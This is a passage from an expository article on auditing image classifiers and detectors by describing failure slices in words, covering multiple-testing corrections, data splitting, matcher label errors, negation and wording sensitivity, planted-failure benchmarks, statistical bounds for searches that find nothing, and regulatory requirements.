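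The interval accounts only for random variation in which pictures were sampled, not for a search that favors easy pictures or for another property that often occurs with the one described. For example, a system that fails on cyclists at night may be failing because of rain on those nights. Zhang and colleagues use their trend test because a high error rate alone doesn't prove a systematic failure. Edited pictures, like those of LANCE, can help find the cause.

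### Testing many descriptions

Language models can produce hundreds of hypotheses in a few minutes, and some false ones will pass a test by luck. Auditors often accept a finding when its p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the probability that a slice no worse than the baseline would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If 100 hypotheses are all false, about five will still pass.

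*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem for Slice Finder, an early tool for tables of data. At the 5% significance level, eight independent tests of false hypotheses have a 34% chance of producing at least one apparent finding (1 − 0.95⁸), and 100 tests have a chance of over 99%. Slice Finder also requires the difference to be large, because a trivial difference can be statistically significant when there is enough data.

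The share of findings that are false depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. If an auditor tests 120 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, the test might detect 16 of the true ones, while five of the 100 false ones also pass by chance. About a quarter of the 21 findings would then be false. If only two of the 120 were true, the same test would produce mostly false findings.

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. It makes even one false finding unlikely but discards many true ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings among all findings, known as the **false discovery rate**. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one that satisfies

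p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

The auditor accepts that hypothesis and all those before it. In this example with ten hypotheses, the first p-value is for the slice with 12 failures in 40 images, and the four p-values not shown are all above 0.1.

| Rank k | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Plain 5% test | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni (0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
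| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 6 | 0.048 | 0.030 | Accept | Reject | Reject |

Researchers who audit models for unfairness use the procedure to decide which groups of people to flag, as in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026). Written descriptions often pick out overlapping groups, such as "cyclists at night" and "cyclists in rain". *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that the procedure still works on overlapping groups when samples are large, the baseline is known, and each outcome is either right or wrong.

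The 5% limit is an average over many audits, so a particular list can contain a larger share of false findings. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that if no group truly exceeds the allowed gap, every flag is false. In that case, the procedure limits the chance of flagging anything.

An auditor who thinks of new hypotheses along the way doesn't know in advance how many tests there will be. Slice Finder handles this with α-investing, in which the auditor starts with a set amount of allowed false-positive risk, uses some of it on each test and regains some with each finding. Chung and colleagues preferred this method because the other two corrections need the number of tests in advance or become too strict when that number is large.

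### Why the test needs new data

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help if the auditor counts only the hypotheses that looked promising. Suppose a system fails on 10% of cases in every slice, and a program examines 100 slices of 20 images each. By chance, about one slice will have at least six failures, a rate of 30% or more. If the auditor sees only that slice and tests it on the same 20 images, the high failure rate will be statistically significant. On 20 new images from the slice, the system will fail on two on average.

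The usual solution is to split the data before the search starts. The program can group errors, try thousands of combinations and suggest descriptions on one half, and the auditor then tests the remaining descriptions on the other half. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* recommends this kind of split when the number of possible groups is unlimited, as it is for written descriptions. Splitting also allows a less severe correction for multiple testing, because if the search on the first half narrows several thousand hypotheses to ten, the auditor has to correct for only ten tests on the second.

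The two halves must be independent. All X-rays from the same patient should go in the same half, as should all frames from the same drive. Otherwise, the second half may contain near-copies of the errors that suggested the hypothesis.

### Correcting for a matcher's mistakes

A person can check whether 50 images match a description, but not 200,000. Gannamaneni and colleagues use CLIP to label every image for a fixed list of attributes, such as "wearing a hat", and check only 60 images for each label by hand. They use the share of wrong labels to estimate what the failure rate would have been with perfect labels.

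Let s be the system's true failure rate on people with hats and r its rate on people without them. The auditor can't observe either directly, but can observe a, the failure rate where the matcher reports a hat, and b, the rate where it reports none. If P is the share of "hat" labels that are right and Q the share of "no hat" labels that are right, then

a = P · s + (1 − P) · r

b = (1 − Q) · s + Q · r

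Each observed rate is a mixture of the two true rates. Solving the two equations for s gives

s = [a · Q − b · (1 − P)] / (P + Q − 1)

Suppose the matcher's "hat" labels are right 80% of the time and its "no hat" labels 95% of the time. The system fails on 26% of the images labeled "hat" and 11% of those labeled "no hat". After correction for the wrong labels, the failure rate on images that do show a hat is (0.26 × 0.95 − 0.11 × 0.20) / 0.75, or 30%, which is four percentage points higher than the measured rate.

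The two label accuracies are estimates. If 48 of 60 checked "hat" labels are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 68% to 88%. The corrected rate would then be between 28% and 34%, so the uncertainty matters little in this case.

An error in *a* changes the answer much more when the matcher is poor. If *P* is 0.55 and *Q* is 0.50, the denominator is 0.05, and an error of one point in *a* moves the answer by ten points. Gannamaneni and colleagues discard a slice as invalid when the denominator is close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same instability in a related formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, for language models that grade answers.

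The celebrity portraits provide a test, because people had labelled the attributes. The table shows the classifier's failure rate on four slices, in percent.

| Slice | With CLIP's labels | After correction | With human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with hats | 38 | 61 | 69 |
| Young people with hats | 34 | 54 | 50 |
| People with hats who are not smiling | 36 | 60 | 45 |
| People with hats and no beard | 33 | 69 | 51 |

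Failure rates calculated from CLIP's labels were too low in all seven slices that Gannamaneni and colleagues listed. The corrected rates were closer to the true rates in five slices but too high in six, by as much as 18 points. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating a fault is safer than underestimating it. That is reasonable when an auditor is choosing what to examine next, but a corrected rate shouldn't be the final estimate of how often a system fails.

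The correction also removed an apparent finding. With CLIP's labels alone, the worst slice was people with hats and pale skin. CLIP is poor at recognising pale skin, so the method marked the slice as invalid. Pale skin may still matter, but the auditor would need better labels to find out.

The formula assumes that the matcher's mistakes are independent of the system's, but a dark or blurred picture can cause both to make mistakes. Suppose the matcher finds three quarters of the hats, and the system fails on 20% of those and on 60% of the hats the matcher misses. The system's true failure rate on hats is then 30%, but with the same label accuracies as before, the formula gives about 19%. Gannamaneni and colleagues also derive a full formula that allows for this, but it needs so much hand labelling that they use the simple one.

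Leaving out pedestrians who appeared very small reduced labelling errors in street scenes, because neither CLIP nor people could label them reliably. The results then apply only to pedestrians who appear larger in the image. An auditor also has to check the labels again for each collection of images, because their accuracy can vary. CLIP's label "young" was right for 69% of pedestrians in one set of driving images, 56% in another and 42% in a set of railway scenes.

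## How the auditor's wording changes what is found

Two auditors with the same worry can search the same pictures and report different failures because they used different words. Each can search only for problems they think of. Their wording affects how broad a range of pictures the search covers, and the matcher may select different pictures from the ones they meant.

### Snow on the road or snow on the sign

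Johnson and colleagues use the example of a car's detector that seems to miss stop signs in snowy places. Suppose a test set has 200 photographs of stop signs. Forty are winter scenes, and in ten of those, snow covers part of the sign.

| Photographs | Missed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All stop signs | 19 of 200 | 9.5% |
| In winter | 11 of 40 | 27.5% |
| In winter, covered by snow | 8 of 10 | 80% |
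| In winter, sign clear | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Other seasons | 8 of 160 | 5% |

An auditor who writes "stop signs in winter" reports a miss rate of 27.5%, and one who writes "stop signs covered by snow" reports 80%. Both figures are correct, but they lead to different repairs. The first auditor's company might collect more photographs in snowy regions or delay the launch there, the two responses Johnson and colleagues mention. If the new photographs resembled the old ones, three quarters of them would show uncovered signs, which the detector already handles fairly well. The second auditor's company would look for covered signs or make some. It might also store the positions of stop signs on a map, since no detector can find a sign that snow hides completely.

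A broad description can also hide the failure. If the test set had 200 winter photographs but still only ten with covered signs, the same miss rates would give 13.5% for winter and 5% for other seasons, a gap of 8.5 points, which is below the 10-point margin of Eyuboglu and colleagues. Treating "passing" and "overtaking" as the same manoeuvre in driving searches has the same effect.

Narrow descriptions leave fewer cases to count. With eight misses in ten photographs, the 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate runs from 49% to 94%. For the clear winter signs, it runs from 3% to 26%, so it is unclear whether winter itself makes signs harder to detect. "Covered by snow" could also be too narrow. If leaves and stickers cause the same trouble, "partly covered" would describe the failure better. To check this, the auditor would need photographs of signs with other coverings.

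### Why "without a drain" is a hard query

A matcher can mishandle a careful description, especially one that says what is absent. Alhamoud and colleagues built NegBench, which has 79,000 test cases for descriptions with words such as "no" and "without". In one task, a model must choose the right caption for a picture from four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On a set of everyday photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right caption named something in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it said what was absent. CLIP-type models often chose captions that wrongly said an object was absent, such as "This image does not include a cat" for a picture of a cat, apparently because the caption mentions a cat.

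A version of CLIP about seven times as large did no better, and neither did two newer encoders. On chest X-rays, adding a negated option lowered the scores of two medical models by 15.8% and 33.2%.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, explain why a similarity search has this trouble. Take two X-rays that differ only in whether they show a drain. In a simplified model where each concept has its own direction in the joint embedding, the difference between their scores is

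s(no drain) − s(drain) = −α · β

Here α is the drained X-ray's component along the "drain" direction, and β is the query's component along the same direction. Since α is positive, the undrained X-ray ranks higher only if β is negative. In the example below, the first number in each vector stands for "chest X-ray" and the second for "drain". The undrained image also has components in other directions, where the query has none.

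| Treatment of "drain" in the query | Query | X-ray with drain (0.8, 0.6) | X-ray without (0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As something present | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Ignored | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| As something to avoid | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 | 0.64 |

Only the last query gives the auditor what they asked for, and training does little to produce that result. Training pulls a caption that says "without a drain" towards images that lack one, and those images have a component of zero along the drain direction. At best, β also falls to zero, and the presence of a drain then has no effect on the match.

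The proof covers only the part of training that pulls matching pairs together. For the part that pushes mismatched pairs apart, Kim and colleagues offer a rougher argument that the model learns a shift for "without" that does not depend on the object. Negated captions are also rare. They cite a count in which only 0.7% of the captions in a large web collection contained a negation word.

### Searching for the drain and keeping the rest

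An auditor looking for X-rays without a chest drain can avoid the word "without" by searching for drains and keeping the images that match least, as LADDER does. The search should be limited to X-rays that show a collapsed lung, because most images in a hospital's archive that have no drain show no collapsed lung either.

This works well only if the matcher rarely misses a drain. Suppose 800 of 1,000 images of collapsed lungs show a drain, and the matcher flags 90% of these but also flags 5% of the images without one. The unflagged images then include 190 without a drain and 80 with one. A classifier that detects 60% of the undrained cases and 95% of the drained ones would appear to detect about 70% of undrained cases instead of 60%. The auditor can reduce this error by keeping only the images that the matcher scores lowest for a drain and checking a sample by eye.

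Kim and colleagues build the same idea into a single score. Their method removes the "drain" direction from the query, then subtracts a penalty if the image resembles "a drain". They tested it on everyday images and video, with queries such as "a car is present but no traffic light". For SigLIP2, a 2025 encoder, accuracy on NegBench's caption task for one set of photographs was 23.9% with neither step, 55.1% with the direction removed and 81.0% with the penalty added as well. The method sometimes penalizes images that do not contain the unwanted object, and nobody has shown that it works for drains on X-rays. *SpaceVLM* (2025) also splits a query into what should be present and what should not.

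With a VLM, the auditor can ask "Is a chest drain visible?" and keep the images that get a "no". This is probably safer than asking a negated question. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 VLMs on 7,379 two-choice questions and found that they did much worse on negated questions than on the originals. As model size increased, performance first fell and then improved.

Newer VLMs still have trouble with the more open task of listing what is missing from a scene. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, using pictures of hazards such as an angle grinder with no guard. Their result is weaker evidence of how VLMs handle a plain question about one named object, which is all an auditor needs to ask here.

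### Word order and relations

"Snow on a stop sign" and "a stop sign on snow" contain the same words. A matcher that ignores word order could therefore broaden a search for the first phrase, returning clear signs in snowy streets as well as snow-covered signs. If it returned ten of each, and the detector missed eight of the covered signs and one of the clear ones, the measured miss rate would be 45% instead of the 80% for covered signs alone.

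The classic evidence for this weakness is *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022). A "bag of words" is a sentence treated as an unordered collection of words. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) describes the 2022 study's test, ARO, which has more than 50,000 cases. In one, BLIP, an image-text model, chose "the grass is eating the horse" over the correct caption with 81% confidence.

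Ma, Hong and colleagues published another test, CREPE, in the same year. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* cites it as one source for its warning about complex descriptions. Alhamoud and colleagues criticise CREPE for its rigid, templated negations, and the paper introducing a later test, SugarCrepe, reports biases in ARO's wrong captions.

The problem has since shrunk a great deal in VLMs but not in models that compare vectors. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports results on Winoground, the word-order benchmark, using its strictest score, which requires the right caption for both pictures and the right picture for both captions. Guessing gives about 17%, and people score an estimated 85.5%. SigLIP, a CLIP-type model, scored 10%, while GPT-4.1, a VLM from April 2025, scored 70%. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning* reports 66% for the best open-source system.

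Zhu and colleagues also raised GPT-4.1's score to 91% by using the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two pictures, but an auditor's search has no such pairs. When a description depends on who does what to whom, the auditor can use vectors to make a shortlist and a VLM to check it.

### The same question in other words

A harmless change of wording can change which cases even a simple description returns. In *PRSM*, Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025) reworded captions such as "A photo of a young female academic" and compared the 100 images that CLIP ranked highest for each version. Changing "an image of" to "a picture of" left 89% of the images the same, compared with 64% when a language model rewrote the whole caption and 63% when both descriptive words were replaced with synonyms.

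The changed images are not necessarily wrong. If a collection contains a thousand suitable pictures, two equally good queries can each return a different hundred of them. Some of the synonyms also differ slightly in meaning. Schlegel and colleagues did not measure whether the failure rate changes along with the images, which an auditor needs to know.

VLMs are also sensitive to wording. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 rewordings with the same meaning. Between 3% and 37% of the rewordings changed a model's answer, depending on the model and the dataset. Changes of vocabulary, such as replacing "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", altered only 6% to 8% of answers, while changes of framing, such as replacing "Is there X?" with "Can X be identified?", altered 25% to 35%.

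One model, MedGemma 4B, was less likely to answer "yes" to formal questions such as "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?" than to casual ones such as "Does this show a big heart?" A radiologist who uses the formal question might get a smaller slice of images than an engineer who uses the casual one, even though both are looking for enlarged hearts.

Average accuracy can hide the effects of wording. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found no measurable loss of accuracy when four systems for pathology images received reworded questions, although 8% to 23% of the answers changed. Two wordings could therefore produce matchers that are equally accurate but select different slices.

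Answers to simple visual questions are more stable. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), three VLMs gave the same answer about 94% of the time when a question about an object's colour was reworded. Reversing a question about size to "Which is smaller?" reduced agreement to roughly chance. *PARC* (2025) also found that plain rephrasing affects VLMs less than antonyms do. An auditor searching for small pedestrians should check the matcher's answers for "small" separately, rather than assume they are the reverse of its answers for "large".

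Consistent answers do not prove that a matcher is good, either. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with blank images, and MedGemma 27B still gave the same answers 85% of the time. The smaller version, which changed its answers more often when they reworded the questions, gave the same answers 66% of the time. Some of the larger model's consistency may come from relying little on the image.

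### What testers think of asking

A matcher can only search for what the auditor asks about. Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Testers' Biases* that testers tend to look near problems they have already found. An auditor who finds a failure in snow may then try ice, sleet and slush, but never think of stickers or low sun.

The testing tool Weaver prompts a language model for ideas related to a starting word in 25 ways, such as its types, causes and usual locations. It then recommends ten ideas that are relevant but far apart in meaning, and the tester can request more. Twenty graduate students used it to test how well ChatGPT recognised opinions about feminism and climate change. They identified 57.6% more ideas worth testing with Weaver than without it, and the ideas covered more distinct subjects.

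However, testers found about 11 failing tests on average, with or without Weaver. Yang and colleagues expect a longer session would show a benefit, but they did not run one. The audited system was a language model, so a tester could write a new case in seconds. Auditors of vision systems or robots might test even fewer of the extra ideas, because finding a photograph or setting up a robot takes longer.

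In a separate check closer to image auditing, Yang and colleagues started Weaver with the word "pedestrian" and compared its ideas with 146 concepts from earlier work on pedestrian detection. Weaver covered 91.8% of those concepts. Across the four subjects they checked, it tended to miss very specific ideas and combinations of two ideas. Missing combinations matters for vision systems because some failures occur only when several features appear together, as when classifiers mistook small orange minivans in snow for snowplows.

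Vocabulary can also limit a search. A British auditor may write "chest drain" where an American writes "chest tube", and a matcher trained on American reports may have seen "chest tube" far more often. The studies by Schlegel and colleagues and by Sadanandan and Behzadan do not isolate regional terms or compare languages, so the size of this effect is unknown. Professional terms can also mislead by making a fault seem narrower than it is, as "portable" did when the fault concerned all frontal X-rays.

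### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Using several wordings has fairly good support and takes little extra work. In the DrML tests on faces, a fuller set of sentences predicted the classifier's performance far better than one crude sentence per slice. The auditor should choose the wordings before seeing any failure rates and report the range of results. Picking the wording with the largest gap afterwards would amount to testing many hypotheses and keeping the most extreme result, which may be due to chance. Using several wordings also won't correct an error that affects all of them, such as "without" being ignored.

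Two other remedies make the matcher less sensitive to wording. Sadanandan and Behzadan rewrote every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", which reduced the rate of changed answers from 15.6% to 12.4% with little loss of accuracy. *Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing* (2024) retrained CLIP's text encoder on paraphrases. In its examples, the retrained encoder gave more consistent results for "a remote control" and a wordy description of one. Neither remedy helps if the chosen description is too broad.

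Of the ways to widen a search, drawing hypotheses from the data has the most direct evidence, because it led GH-ESD to failures that its language model had not suggested.

The case for using several auditors is weaker. Three students who looked at the same slice usually did not all agree on a description, so a group will produce more hypotheses than one person. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss the hypotheses, but they did not test whether discussion leads to better ones. Domain experts know more of the relevant vocabulary, and it was a radiologist who noticed the missing drains. But Johnson and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both recruited students as participants, so neither study shows how much an expert adds.

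Retrieving counter-examples might reduce confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Most tools instead retrieve more cases like those that suggested the hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues propose showing cases that contradict it, and one of their participants asked to see other images to check "how good my label (hypothesis) was". They did not test the proposal, but SAIA offers some indirect support, since its conclusions became more accurate when it tested them in a similar way.

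An auditor who suspects that winter causes the detector's failures would look at the 29 winter stop signs that it found. Of these, 27 are clear of snow, which suggests that the problem is snow on the sign.

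## What a search that finds no failure shows

Suppose an auditor tries thirty descriptions on a stop-sign detector, and its miss rate on the images matching each description is close to its usual rate. Either the detector has no serious weakness or the search missed one. The more likely the search was to find an existing weakness, the more the result should reassure the auditor.

### How a real failure stays hidden

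A search may find no failure because the auditor never described the one that exists. Language models can add descriptions but can't make the list complete, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the hypotheses GH-ESD generates may be incomplete. A fixed vocabulary limits the search even more. *CB-SLICE* (2026) explains errors using a set of named concepts, and leaves cases where that set is incomplete or unavailable to future work.

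Some failures cannot be described in ordinary words. Changing the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see can change a classifier's answer, yet any sentence that fits the altered photograph fits the original just as well. Faint sensor noise causes the same problem. To test for such faults, an auditor has to change the input values directly, for example by adding measured amounts of noise to ordinary images.

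A search with a good description still finds nothing if the data contain no matching cases, as when the description mentions snow but every recording comes from a city without it. A few matching cases may not be enough either, because it is hard to distinguish a weakness from chance with so few.

The matcher can also fail to return cases that exist. This matters most when the matcher and the audited system do poorly on the same images. Suppose a hospital has 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains. The matcher returns the 50 with the largest collapses, and the classifier detects all of them. The classifier misses 30 of the 50 fainter ones that the matcher did not return. The audit finds no failures, although the true miss rate is 30%. A second search with the same matcher would probably return the same clear images.

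### SpotCheck: counting the misses

Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a test with planted failures, to count how many of them a search misses. It uses artificial images of squares, rectangles, circles and text, which vary in size, colour and texture. A classifier has to decide whether each image contains a square.

To plant a failure, the team chose a combination of five to seven features, such as a speckled background, some text and a striped orange square. They then mislabeled every training image that had that combination. The trained classifiers were almost always wrong on such images but about 99% accurate on others, so they were unlikely to have other sizable weaknesses.

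The team made 100 configurations, each with its own type of images, its own classifier and one to three planted failures. Four slice discovery methods then examined test images with squares and returned up to ten groups each. A group "belongs" to a planted failure if at least 80% of its images come from that slice. The method has found the failure if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the slice. Two measures follow:

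- The **discovery rate** is the number of planted failures found, divided by the number planted.
- The false discovery rate is the number of groups that belong to no planted failure, divided by the number of groups considered.

For example, a slice might contain 100 images. One group has 50 images, 45 of them from the slice, and another has 40, including 36 other images from the slice. Both groups belong to the failure, and together they contain 81 of its images, so the failure counts as found. With only the first group, it would count as missed, though a person looking at that group might well have recognised it.

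The table gives the averages in percent, along with discovery rates from two later tests on photographs. Barlow, the only method not introduced earlier, divides images with a decision tree.

| Method | Shapes, discovery rate | Shapes, false discovery rate | MS-COCO photographs, discovery rate | Bird photographs, discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43 | 3 | 9 | 39 |
| Spotlight | 79 | 9 | 14 | 56 |
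| Domino | 64 | 7 | 38 | 57 |
| PlaneSpot | 88 | 2 | 48 | 61 |

Barlow's results show why an auditor should not judge a search by the quality of what it returns. Only 3% of its groups on the artificial images were false, yet it missed more than half of the planted failures. (The team could calculate the false discovery rate only for configurations in which a method found something.)

### What made failures harder to find

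Every method found a smaller share of a classifier's failures when the classifier had more of them. One cause was merging, in which a method puts images from two failures into one group. Of the images in failures that PlaneSpot missed, 57% were in merged groups, compared with 33% to 39% for the other methods. An auditor who looks at such a group may see no common theme and discard it. In eight of the ten configurations inspected for severe merging by PlaneSpot, the failures were easy to tell apart by eye on its two-dimensional map. The grouping step was therefore at fault, and a person looking at the map might have done better.

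Every method except Spotlight had more trouble finding failures that depended on more features, and so occurred in fewer images. All four methods had trouble when a failure depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image.

The settings mattered as much as the choice of method. On the 20 configurations that the team used for tuning, Spotlight found 88% of failures when its minimum group size was set to 0.01 or 0.02, but only 49% at 0.005 and 48% at 0.04. The team could pick a good value because they already knew what the failures were. An auditor doesn't know this, so an empty result may just reflect a poor setting.

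### From shapes to photographs

In the MS-COCO test, the classifiers had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted failures were groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". The classifiers learned all their intended weaknesses in 65 of 90 configurations. The team lowered both 80% thresholds to 50% to make failures easier to find, but discovery rates still fell sharply, and PlaneSpot, the best of the four methods, missed more than half of the failures.

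Having more failures, and more specific ones, had the same effects here, but the ranking of the methods changed. Domino did worse than Spotlight on shapes but much better on photographs, partly because it uses CLIP's vectors, which suit photographs. When the team gave Domino the classifier's own vectors instead, its discovery rate on shapes rose from 64% to 80%.

The bird test used pictures from OpenImages, another large collection, and each planted failure involved one kind of bird, such as chickens. Rates were higher partly because the rule was looser, requiring a method to return only 30% of a slice.

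These rates are probably higher than a search would achieve in practice. A classifier that is almost always wrong on a slice produces a large, uniform set of errors to group, but most real weaknesses are milder. Milder weaknesses were also hard to plant. When the team mislabelled only 30% of the images in each slice, the classifiers learned the intended failures in 5 of 50 configurations. SpotCheck also scores groups of images, so a search that must describe the failure in words could go wrong at that step too.

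### What no failures in 50 cases proves

A clean result on one description has an exact statistical meaning. If the system's true failure rate on the slice is p, the chance that n independent cases contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 cases the limit is 5.8%, so the system could still fail on about one matching case in 17. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000.

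The limit applies only to the description tested, and only to cases like those the matcher returned. In the X-ray example, the formula gives 5.8% for the 50 clear images, while the true miss rate over all 100 is 30%. If ten of the 50 cases don't fit the description, only 40 count, and the limit rises to 7.2%. An auditor who finds no failures for 20 descriptions, with 50 cases each, and wants 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold must replace 0.05 with 0.05/20 in the formula, which raises each limit to 11.3%.

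Most systems make some errors everywhere, so "no failure" usually means that no slice looked worse than average. But a slice can look average in a small sample and still be worse. Suppose a detector misses 10% of ordinary stop signs and 5 of 50 stop signs at night. Both rates are 10%, but the 95% Wilson interval for the night signs runs from about 4% to 21%, so the true gap could exceed the 10-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues used.

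### How likely the search was to miss something

Domino identified 36% of the planted slices in its own benchmark. If a search has the same chance of finding each of three failure modes, independently of the others, it will miss all three about 26% of the time (0.64³) and find all three less than 5% of the time. Assuming independence is generous, since SpotCheck's results suggest that each failure becomes harder to find when there are several.

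An auditor can also work out how far an empty result should change a prior belief. Kaur's measure for this is the ratio

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

where q₁ is the chance that the procedure reports a fault if there is one, and q₀ is the chance that it reports a fault if there is none. The auditor multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. Suppose the auditor thinks it equally likely that a classifier does or doesn't have a certain weakness. With q₁ at 0.36 and no false alarms, the odds fall from 1 to 0.64, and the probability of the weakness falls from 50% to 39%.

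If q₁ were 0.90, the share of expert slices that GH-ESD covered, the probability would fall to 9%. But the 0.90 comes from a benchmark that contained only errors the experts had listed, so it is too optimistic for an open-ended search.

### Estimating what remains

Two independent searches give a rough idea of how many failure modes both missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist marks the fish in one catch, returns them to the lake and sees what share of a second catch has marks. If 100 fish were marked and 20% of the second catch have marks, those 100 are probably about 20% of the lake's fish, which suggests a total of about 500.

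Software engineers have used the same idea since Eick and colleagues treated the defects each inspector found as one catch, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026).

Suppose one search finds 12 failure modes and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The first search found 6 of the second's 10, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the failure modes, there are 12/0.6 = 20 in total. The two searches together found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four remain unfound. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and by a standard approximation the total could be as high as about 25.

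Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If both searches use CLIP and there are ten more failures that CLIP cannot represent, the true total is 30, but the overlap does not change, so the estimate is still 20. Pairing different kinds of search, such as error grouping and a radiologist's own list, reduces this problem. False findings make the estimate too high. If two of the second search's ten findings were not real failures, the correct estimate would be 12 × 8/6, or 16.

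The Good–Turing estimate is the estimated probability that the next case will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. To calculate it, the auditor runs the system on n random cases from ordinary use, sorts the failures into kinds, and divides the number of kinds that occurred exactly once by n. Six such kinds in 2,000 cases give an estimate of 0.3%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies this reasoning to programs, treating each kind of behaviour as a species. In simulations with known defects, *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) found that the average estimate never fell below the true average.

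An auditor who checks the estimate after every batch and stops at the first low value tends to stop too early. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper limit that remains valid no matter when the auditor stops. They tested it on coding agents, but the method requires only that auditors can recognise failures and tell new kinds from old. Searching by description doesn't normally produce suitable data, because it deliberately picks unusual cases.

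### A false sense of security

Eyuboglu and colleagues warn in Domino's ethics statement that the tool may miss failure modes however well it works, and that developers may then trust a model that fails on slices the tool never returned. They say it is critical to keep running standard evaluations on accurately labelled, representative test sets. They also ask whether encoders trained on web data make failures on underrepresented groups less likely to be found.

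If standard testing continues, a partial search is still better than none, because developers can repair or warn about each failure it finds. However, Plumb and colleagues cite earlier work in which repairing a single weakness often made others worse. A developer who knows about only one of three weaknesses could therefore make the system worse overall by repairing it, and should repeat the whole test set after each repair.

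There is little direct evidence on whether audit tools make people overconfident. The user studies of AdaVision and Domino described earlier mainly measured what people found. A useful start would have been to ask the AdaVision testers who found no bugs how reliable they thought the system was.

Indirect evidence suggests that finding no failures in a search may make people overconfident. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) surveyed practitioners, who rated their comfort with a piece of code at 4.5 out of 10 when a setting called "safe mode" was off and 7.8 when it was on. The label raised their confidence, but the survey alone can't show that they were overconfident. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that language models looking for security flaws in software tended to check alarms against the code but accept assurances. Perhaps an assurance gives a reason to stop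 looking, though people may behave differently from the models.

### What regulators ask for

In draft guidance, the US medical regulator, the FDA, asks manufacturers to show that their test data represent the intended patients. It asks them to describe the data by disease severity, age, sex, race, equipment and site, and to report results for the subgroups they have identified. If some of this information is missing, they should explain why and justify using the data without it. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

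A manufacturer who never thought of chest drains could satisfy that list. However, the draft mentions intensive care as a setting to record, and comparing it with other wards might expose the problem indirectly.

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules centre on a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the rules prescribe no fixed test procedures. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the draft set no quantitative performance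 requirements. If the rules required manufacturers to find a certain share of failure modes, it would be impossible to check whether they had.

The draft did require manufacturers to describe the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, including roads, weather, lighting and other road users. An auditor can turn these into written descriptions and count how many the tests covered. Five kinds of weather, four of lighting and six of road make 120 combinations, and testing each with 50 matching cases would require 6,000 cases. This count measures coverage of only the listed conditions, so the tests could still miss failures that depend on something else. The draft also required monitoring after launch, which can catch some of those failures.

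### What an audit report should state

A reader can't judge "no failures found" without details of the search. The auditor should list the exact wording of every description, including the unproductive ones, and state the data's source, when and where it was collected, and who supplied the correct answers.

To judge the matcher's accuracy, the auditor needs to know what share of the returned cases fit the description and what share of all fitting cases were returned. The auditor can estimate the second share by checking a random sample of the cases the matcher rejected. Suppose the matcher returns 50 images that all fit and rejects 10,000 others, and 4 of 200 rejects checked by hand also fit. The matcher has then missed about 200 fitting images, and an audit of the 50 covers only about a fifth of the total. The auditor should also run the system on those four, in case the images the matcher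 missed are harder for the system than the ones it returned.

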